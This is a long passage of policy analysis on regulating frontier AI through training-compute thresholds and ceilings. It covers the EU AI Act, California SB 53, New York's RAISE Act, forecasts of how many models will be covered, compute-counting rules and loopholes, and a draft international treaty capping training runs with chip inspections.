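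The executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Specialised biological tools generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so the general threshold would miss them. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for these tools. Researchers have little evidence that more compute reliably makes them more capable, and data quality matters a great deal. A low threshold also covers many more people. At the October 2026 rental price used earlier, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $190,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

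### A fixed number or one that moves with the frontier

A fixed compute threshold is easy to understand, but it covers more models every year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how fast the number of covered models will increase.

Kumar and Manning first estimated the total computing power that companies will use for AI. Records of past training runs suggested that it would grow 6.3-fold a year, while another researcher's forecast, based on chip supply and data-centre construction, suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, which gave about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models and to experiments.

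Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. They assumed that models within a factor of ten of the year's largest one would take roughly 90% of all training compute, as in the data for 2017 to 2023. They let the largest model's share range from about 5% to 50% of the year's training compute. This share strongly affects the result, because at most two developers can train a model that large if each takes half the total, while up to twenty can if each takes 5%. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values, each time filling every size band with randomly chosen models until the band's compute ran out.

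The table gives the median number of models above each threshold at the end of each year, and the range containing 90% of the results.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The early counts fit the forecast well. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, listed 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024. By mid-April 2025, an estimated 30 or so were above 10^25 and two were above 10^26. A straight line between the forecast's figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 gives 29 and two for that date. A year later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold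 within months. This roughly matches the forecast, which implies 32 new ones during 2026.

This agreement covers only the beginning of the period, and the forecast's other check is weak because Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, using data from those years to build it. Every actual count for those years fell within the 90% range. Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, so the true numbers are probably higher than the medians. On the other hand, the European rules do not apply to a model offered only in China, and they may not apply to image and video generators.

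Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold defined relative to the largest model trained so far. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest, the median forecast is that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth. These figures count only one year's releases, while the 165 models in the table are a cumulative total. In 2028 alone, about 48 models would newly pass the fixed threshold of 10^25, compared with about 15 for the relative one.

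A relative threshold covers a steady number of models, which suits an authority with a fixed staff, but it has two drawbacks. A developer cannot tell from its own plans whether the duties will apply, because a rival may release a larger model first. Kumar and Manning's version reduces this problem by fixing the reference model for three months at a time. The more serious drawback is that a model could fall out of the rules because another company trained a bigger one, even if it can still guide a novice through making a pathogen. A relative threshold makes more sense for finding unknown dangers, since people have the least experience with the largest new models.

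The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches somewhat awkwardly. Its threshold is a fixed number, but it is meant to identify models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean that the European Commission should raise the threshold as the frontier advances. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act itself. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission put a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, but by April it had not committed to changing it. *Article 51* in the Commission's online edition, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026,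 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

### Adding a test of cost or revenue

Legislators can exempt small companies by combining a compute threshold with a second test. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 added a $100 million cost test, and New York's RAISE Act originally had the same two tests, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

A cost test makes the scope of a law depend on the market for chips. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, so a $100 million test would not have covered the model. At the October 2026 rental price, the same run costs about $190 million, so the test would cover it. Over longer periods prices have tended to fall, and Heim and Koessler cite research showing that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If that trend resumed,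 the $190 million run would drop below $100 million in about two years, although the model would be just as capable.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and has some duties. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer" and has more. The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts the same scheme, with the same compute and revenue figures (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She wrote in a memorandum that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity"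 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

Revenue is easy to verify from a company's accounts and does not change with the price of chips. It is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford lawyers and safety staff, but not to what their models can do. A new company can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very capable model before it has many customers. The test also takes effect late. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the test uses gross revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer only in 2028.

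Other measures that could be paired with compute relate more directly to danger. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users to catch the most widely used ones. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission already considers capabilities and reach, among other criteria, when it decides whether to treat a model below the threshold like one above it. The Act presumes that a model has significant reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

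### Which duties follow

Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government about planned or ongoing training above the threshold, report how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of any *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not require companies to do red-teaming or install particular protections, but Heim and Koessler thought it would push them to do both, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible. Pistillo and colleagues note that President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

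The EU's requirements go further. *Article 52* in the European Commission's edition gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes the threshold, or after the company learns that it will. Since developers plan large runs in advance, the notice may be due before training begins. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as posing "systemic risk". *Article 55* sets out the duties of evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security described earlier, and requires adversarial testing as part of the evaluation. Companies can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*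 (Stan, 2026).

The duty to reduce risks seems to conflict with Heim and Koessler's principle that compute alone should not determine safeguards. They think the code of practice can resolve this by linking specific safeguards to test results. A company whose model passed 10^25 operations but showed no dangerous abilities would then have little to do beyond testing and reporting.

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on matters such as the model's intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments in its model release reports. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not forbid releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. New York's amended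 law is similar, but it gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, so developers' duties there may grow.

| Law | Compute threshold | Second test | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | None | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
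| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish model reports and report incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as California | Similar to California, with further rules possible | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Three models under the European and Californian rules

Suppose companies release three new general-purpose models in both Europe and California in December 2026. Model A took 10^24 operations to train. Model B took 3.8 × 10^25, the figure Kumar and Manning use for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Model C took 2 × 10^26, which would cost about $380 million at the October 2026 rental price. None of the companies has trained a larger model before.

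| Model | Developer's revenue last year | Duties in the EU | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10^24 FLOP | $20 million | Those for all general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy | None |
| B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | $5 billion | The same, plus all duties for systemic-risk models | None |
| C, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $50 million | As for B | Publish a model report and report critical incidents |
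| C, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $5 billion | As for B | The same, plus publish and follow a safety framework and summarise risk assessments |

California's compute threshold is ten times Europe's, so Model B's developer has the full set of European duties and none in California. Its revenue of $5 billion a year makes no difference, because California's revenue test matters only once a company has trained a model above 10^26 operations. The revenue test also has a weakness. An established company that made Model C would have to publish a safety framework, but a new company would not, even though a company that can raise $380 million for computing can surely afford to write one.

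### Harmless models caught and dangerous models missed

Any threshold will sometimes impose duties on a harmless model and sometimes miss a dangerous one, and moving it reduces one error but increases the other. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26. Raising the European threshold of 10^25 to the American figure of 10^26 would therefore exempt 53 models.

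Whether that would be wise depends on what the duties cost and how often such models are dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that testing a model costs $2 million, safeguards cost another $50 million, and one model in a hundred has a dangerous ability. Suppose also that the tests always find it and the safeguards always prevent the harm.

| Rule for the 53 models | Total cost | Harm per dangerous model at which the rule pays for itself |
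|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for all of them, without tests | $2.65 billion | $5 billion |
| Tests for all, safeguards only where tests find a danger | $132.5 million on average | $250 million |

If every model covered needs safeguards, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if a dangerous model would otherwise cause more than $5 billion of harm. If models are tested first, the figure falls to $250 million, which is half the damage at which SB 1047 would have counted a cyberattack as critical. This is the practical case for using compute as a first filter, since a regulator can reasonably include many harmless models if most of them need only a test. Tests sometimes miss dangerous abilities, and if they found only half of them, the break-even harm would rise to $450 million.

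The EU's Act allows for both kinds of error. A company whose model passes the threshold can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines let it base this argument on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The developer of Model B might well succeed, since by late 2026 a model of GPT-4o's size may be far behind the most advanced ones. But the burden of proof is on the company, and if the Commission is not convinced, the duties still apply.

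The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. SB 53 has no comparable procedure for individual models, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside California's definition of a frontier model even if tests show it is more dangerous than a larger one.

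Small models can be dangerous in several ways. A biological tool may be very good at one hazardous task and poor at everything else, and it could not be designated under the EU's rules either, because the EU's threshold applies only to general-purpose models. Developers can also combine models. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes an experiment in which researchers had six openly available models build on one another's answers. The combination scored higher than GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of how well models respond to instructions, although each model had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. A rule applied to each model separately does not account for what the combination can do.

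Harned's other example is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". A company could train a teacher with more than 10^25 operations, keep it off the European market, and sell a student that is almost as capable but took far less compute to train. The Commission could still designate the student, but someone would first have to notice how capable it was. Whether the student exceeds the threshold depends on how much of the teacher's compute counts towards the student's total.

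## Counting the compute and keeping the threshold current

In the EU, a developer does not have to count the operations used to train a teacher model towards the student's total. This rule comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, according to its *General FAQ*. Such counting rules can determine whether a model near the threshold falls above or below it.

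### What goes into the total

When legislators drafted the AI Act, developers used an estimated 90–99% of training compute for *pre-training*, the initial stage of next-token prediction, according to a 2025 essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Developers now use much more compute for other stages. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes many attempts at a problem. A program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Developers also have models write *synthetic data*, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, and use it as training text.

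The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Generating synthetic data counts unless the data is publicly available. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer that merges several models adds up the compute behind each of them. Developers may leave out safety tests, experiments that only taught their staff something, and the training of teacher models and *reward models*, which score attempts during reinforcement learning.

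The table applies these rules to an invented model. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on selected data.

| Use of compute | Amount (10^24 FLOP) | Counts in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | Yes |
| Writing private synthetic data, including discarded drafts | 1.5 | Yes |
| Writing attempts during reinforcement learning | 1.5 | Yes |
| Adjusting parameters during reinforcement learning | 0.6 | Yes |
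| Fine-tuning by the developer | 0.1 | Yes |
| Exploratory experiments | 3.0 | No |
| Training the reward model | 0.3 | No |
| Safety tests | 0.2 | No |
| Training the teacher | 40 | No |

The items that count add up to 1.07 × 10^25 operations, just above the European threshold. If only the operations that directly changed the model's parameters counted, the total would be 7.7 × 10^24, and the heavier duties would not apply. If every item counted, the total would be 5.4 × 10^25.

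Specialists disagree about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series prepared for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) would exclude it when the data could be used to train any model, because such data resembles an ordinary dataset. They would include it when the data is useful only to the model that produced it. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took 10^11, so counting only the compute used to update parameters would have missed more than 99% of the total.

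Their distinction makes sense, but a regulator would have to judge how useful each dataset is to other models. The Commission's version is much easier to apply because a regulator only has to check whether a dataset is public, but a developer can apparently lower its compute total by publishing its synthetic data.

Even with agreed rules, the total is approximate. Developers may estimate it from chip-hours or from parameters and tokens, and the Commission accepts an error of 30%. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They want developers to use both methods and report the geometric mean, the square root of the two results' product. For estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25, this gives about 9.5 × 10^24.

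A large gap between the two estimates can also alert a regulator to undercounting. Regulators could also check cloud companies' records, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need foreign help. Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. This check will become less reliable as developers learn to get more ability from each operation.

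### When another company modifies the model

If the original developer keeps training a model after release, the EU treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to its total. Another company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission set this limit as a fraction because training on a given amount of new text takes more operations when the model is larger.

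A third of the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train Meta's 405-billion-parameter model is about 1.3 × 10^25, which would cost about $24 million at the October 2026 rental price. A company that used more compute than this to modify the model would have to notify the Commission and meet all the duties for systemic-risk models. For a model without systemic risk, the company would have to document only its own changes and data.

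If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and, for other models, a third of 10^23, the amount above which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose. If Meta had kept its compute figure secret, a modifier unable to estimate it would have become a provider by using less than a tenth of the original compute.

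The one-third limit looks too high. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommended that American rules count fine-tuning that exceeds 15% of the original compute, because fine-tuning produced a statistically significant improvement, of about 2%, once it reached 14.4%. Reinforcement learning can achieve far more with a similar share. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about a fifth of its base model's pre-training compute to train R1-Zero to reason, and the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%, according to Epoch AI. Another company could have done that training and stayed below the one-third limit.

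The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet its criterion and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technological change makes that necessary. At the end of July 2026, the criterion for a general-purpose model was still 10^23 operations, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

### Hooker's objection and the case for a crude filter

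Some critics think compute thresholds would be flawed even with better accounting, because compute is a poor guide to danger. Sara Hooker made this case in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), when she headed the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based partly on her essay, argues that more compute does not reliably make a model more capable, and that greater capability does not necessarily make it riskier.

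Cohere says that cleaner data, better model designs and techniques applied after pre-training can all make a model more capable without much extra compute. It gives examples of small models outperforming large ones, such as Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforming Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. In some studies, performance fell as training compute rose.

Comparisons between large and small models are weaker evidence than they appear, because they count parameters, and a small model can take more compute to train than a large one. The European Commission's guidelines include a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train and one with 3.8 billion that took 7.5 × 10^22. Llama-3 8B also came out after Falcon 180B, when developers had better methods, so its success is a good argument against leaving a threshold unchanged for years. It does not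 show that compute is uninformative about models of the same generation.

Cohere argues that a model's danger also depends on the content of its training data, the setting in which people use it, and its safety training. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released by the Chinese developer Moonshot in October 2026, supports the point about training data. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A regulator counting only operations could not have detected this difference. But the previous model had scored only 33%, so removing the material cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models, and a regulator who exempted the new model because of its filtered data would have made a mistake.

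Erben and colleagues reply to Hooker. They accept that smaller models will gain abilities that only large ones used to have, but think the Commission can address this by designating individual models below the threshold. The threshold itself only has to identify the models at the frontier, and do so better than test scores or training costs, which have the drawbacks described earlier.

This is a good defence of using compute as a first filter, provided that the Commission uses its power to designate smaller models. Cohere's worry about incentives also remains, because a developer may put effort into staying just below a threshold instead of making its model safer.

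### Large gains from little extra training

Epoch AI's essay raises three more specific problems. Some operations improve a model much more than others, the usual count omits some of the compute developers use, and a finished product's abilities depend on how people run it.

The main example of unequal operations is OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The table compares GPT-4o with o1-high, the version of o1 that reasons the longest.

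| Test | GPT-4o | o1-high |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5 (difficult mathematics problems) | 50% | 95% |

Epoch AI thinks the same compute spent on more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. If GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the figure used earlier, the extra training raised the total to at most 4.2 × 10^25. Both models are above the European threshold and below the American one, so the same rules would apply to both. But o1-high also uses far more inference compute for each answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

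The share of compute spent on reasoning has probably grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI reported that reasoning compute was rising tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was rising four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that started at 10% of pre-training compute would equal it within four to seven months. After that, it could not grow much faster than developers' total budgets. A count that includes reinforcement learning would then cover most of this compute, but a model trained with 10^25 operations would still be more capable than an earlier model with the same total.

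The count omits some uses of compute, including distillation. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Meta used its large Behemoth model as the teacher for its smaller Llama 4 models. European developers may also leave the training of reward models out of their totals, even though OpenAI researchers partly credited theirs for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI adds that the interactions between these methods are poorly understood, so a regulator could not simply assign each kind of operation a fixed weight.

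Erben and colleagues wrote that compute thresholds would fail entirely if developers stopped training larger base models and kept improving old ones with little extra compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025. The results for o1 and R1-Zero show that such improvement is possible, but the leading companies can apply the same methods to their largest models, so Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. Regulators can therefore still use a threshold to identify the leaders, but it becomes less reliable for followers with smaller budgets.

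### Running a model for longer instead of training it more

A user can often get a better answer by letting a model reason at length, or by having it make many attempts and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of inference compute can usually substitute for a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more inference can substitute for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. They warn that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

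Suppose a developer trains a model with 40 billion parameters using 10^24 operations. Matching its rivals' performance in the usual way would take 10^26. The small model is well below the European threshold. It uses 8 × 10^13 operations to produce an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens, and a thousandfold increase would take 8 × 10^16. An H100 chip at 40% utilisation can perform that many operations in 200 seconds, which costs about 15 cents at the October 2026 rental price.

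The extra inference is negligible for someone with a few difficult questions, such as an intruder looking for a flaw in one hospital's software, but it adds up for a mass-market service. After about 1.2 billion such answers, it would use up everything the developer saved on training. A service giving one answer a day to 100 million people would reach that point in 12 days, so its developer would do better to train the larger model and accept the duties. Trading training for inference is most useful to small groups with hard problems, and attackers are often such groups.

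Pistillo and Villalobos want legislators to account for inference compute. Erben and colleagues think a threshold for developers should not cover it, because customers mostly decide how long to run a model after release. They have a point, since a developer cannot report in advance how customers will use its product. A regulator can address much of the problem during testing by letting the model reason for as long, and make as many attempts, as a determined attacker could afford.

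### How fast a fixed threshold ages

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the required amount halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. A tenfold reduction takes 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months at the central estimate, so an ability that takes 10^26 operations to reach in December 2026 will take 10^25 in March 2029.

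This range fits the 2025 judgement by Erben and colleagues that training compute was still growing faster than efficiency was improving. Training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, so the halving time would have to be longer than five or six months. They stress that the uncertainty is large, because measuring progress properly would require repeating enormous training runs with old and new methods. Breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly, so the decline in required compute is unlikely to be smooth.

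The table shows how much the result depends on the rate. Its last column starts from December 2023, when the EU's institutions agreed on the AI Act.

| Compute for a given ability halves every | Time for a tenfold reduction | Compute needed in December 2026 for an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 months | 6.8 × 10^22 |
| 8 months | 27 months | 4.4 × 10^23 |
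| 14 months | 47 months | 1.7 × 10^24 |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could now use about a sixth of the compute to match a model that was at the European threshold in late 2023. At the central rate, the run would cost roughly $840,000. This matters only if that model's abilities are still dangerous. Some may not be, because people have had time to build defences and can use newer models to help.

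A regulator who wants to track one particular ability has to lower the threshold over time, while one who wants to examine only the most advanced models has to raise it as training runs grow, so no single threshold can do both. Erben and colleagues favour the second approach. They recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26, aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who favoured revising the threshold.

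Abilities can spread much faster than these halving times imply, because companies release models that anyone can download and use without training their own. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026.

If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model and follows this pattern, authorities have about three months to prepare before a downloadable model has it too. That is half the interval between the threshold reviews that Erben and colleagues recommend. The three-month figure comes from general test scores, so the lag for a particular ability may be longer or shorter. A developer can widen the gap in one field by removing material related to it, as Moonshot chose to do with cyberattack material.

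### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to update the threshold regularly. Lowering it brings in old models, universities and small companies, while raising it exempts models whose abilities have not changed. Training runs typically take two to six months, so a revision can also take effect while a developer is partway through a project planned under the old threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall. This would give developers time to plan, but some might schedule their training around the next review. Regulators would also need better evidence on efficiency, and Erben and colleagues raise the possibility of public funding for the necessary experiments.

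Regulators could also adjust the count or combine it with other measures. Pistillo and Villalobos propose allowing for a compute saving of up to tenfold when a developer builds a new model from an existing one, for instance by distillation. With the full adjustment, a student model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations would count as 2 × 10^25 and exceed the European threshold. This would close part of the loophole, but it would also cover students that had learned little from their teachers, and developers would dispute the factor in nearly every case.

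Capability tests, which Epoch AI recommends, would be more informative, especially if testers gave each model the tools and running time that real users have. But at the $2 million per test assumed earlier, testing the 77 models that Kumar and Manning forecast will be above the European threshold by the end of 2026 would cost $154 million. The regulator would also need enough skilled people to check the results.

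Epoch AI's other suggestion is to regulate the organisation instead of the individual model. A law could, for example, impose duties on any company that uses more than a set amount of compute for AI development in a year. The duties would cover all its models, including teacher models and systems that it uses only internally. In the example at the start of this section, the regulator would count all 5.4 × 10^25 operations and would not have to decide which belong to which model. California's revenue test is a small step in this direction.

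This approach would burden a large company's harmless projects unless the law exempted them, and a company might divide its work among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. It would also miss small organisations that start from someone else's model. A group that downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro and trained it further on cyberattack material might use too little compute to count as a large developer or reach the one-third limit for modified models.

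## Putting a ceiling on computing power

Unlike the thresholds described so far, a compute ceiling is a limit that developers may not exceed. One kind limits the compute used in a single training run. Another limits how much of a company's compute may go into AI research, so it also covers experiments and internal use that per-model counts leave out.

### A worldwide limit on training runs

Campaigners have drafted treaties with a ceiling on computing power since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence, published a longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It aims to stop anyone from building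 an AI system that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban would last until researchers know how to build such a system safely, which could take decades.

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto changes to it. The draft sorts training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
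| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

In the monitored band, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and training data and use only methods on an approved list. The agreement's technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. People could keep using existing models of any size. The limit for further training is lower because 50 to 100 models, many of them open-weight, had already passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025.

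The ceiling is a tenth of the European threshold, and several models well behind the frontier exceed it. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The leading models of late 2026 took roughly 10^27, a thousand times the proposed limit, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

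The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the limit is so low. The institute would prefer to limit what models can do, but a developer learns that only after training a model, when it may be too late to contain it. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and the institute compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog, when the driver should brake. It also expects the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and by then better methods will get more out of a run of 10^24 operations. Existing models may already be close to doing AI research by themselves, which would make any limit harder to enforce.

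Countries have agreed before to limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins supports a cautious limit, but not 10^24 operations in particular, since someone equally unsure could argue for 10^23 or 10^25. The institute itself calls the number a best guess and the agreement a gamble that nobody can build a superintelligence with 10^24 operations and present methods.

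### How many chips and days it takes

Whether inspectors could enforce the limit depends on how many chips a violator would need and for how long. The table again assumes H100 chips running at 40% utilisation.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 2.9 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |

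The institute estimates that 16 chips would take 730 days to reach 10^24, assuming they run at top speed throughout. At 40% utilisation, they would take about five years. With 1,000 chips, the run would take 12 days at top speed and 29 days at 40% utilisation. It would cost about $1.9 million at the October 2026 rental price. Many small companies could afford that, so the ceiling would stop them as well as large ones.

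### Checking the chips

The draft agreement concentrates on groups of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and individuals rarely own that many. Governments would have 120 days to find all such groups within their borders, move them to declared facilities and submit a register, which they would update every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, because otherwise an owner could report chips as scrapped and keep using them.

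To find undeclared chips, governments would combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. Inspectors at declared sites would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. These checks would require regular physical access at first, but Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips can later handle some of them.

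Large sites are fairly easy to check, since the chips are expensive, few companies make them, and intelligence agencies probably know where the big data centres are. Small sites are harder to check. Someone who linked ten hidden groups of 16 chips could reach 10^24 operations in about six months. This would violate the agreement, which counts chips that work together as one group wherever they are. But the institute concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor groups of 16 chips.

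Inspectors would also have more to monitor over time. Scher and colleagues round the earlier efficiency estimate to a threefold fall in required compute each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to watch groups of about five H100s after one year, two after two years, and less than one chip after three to keep the same control over what people can build. Scher and colleagues do not want governments monitoring home computers, so they propose banning research that would make training more efficient. Inspectors would verify the ban by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

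A lasting ceiling on training runs thus requires banning a branch of research, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge is normally a bad idea. This ban would also be hard to get right. They give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which delivered roughly two years' worth of efficiency gains in one step. If a few people made a similar discovery in secret, the 10^24 limit could become far too high before inspectors knew about it.

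### Limiting speed as well as the total

A limit on training compute also doesn't restrict how long people can run a finished model or how many copies they can run. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes in *Keep the Future Human* to limit both the total compute used to train a model and the speed at which it runs, measured in operations per second. The second limit would restrict how much reasoning and other work a system could do in a given time, even if its developer had found a way to train it with very little compute.

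Suppose the speed limit were 10^20 operations a second, which is about what 100,000 H100s can do at their peak. A model with 400 billion parameters needs 8 × 10^11 operations per token, so it could produce 125 million tokens a second, enough for more than a million copies each writing 100 tokens a second. A regulator would have to decide when copies count as one system. Presumably they should if they are cooperating on one research project but not if they are holding separate conversations with customers, though a regulator who can see only the chips may be unable to tell which is happening.

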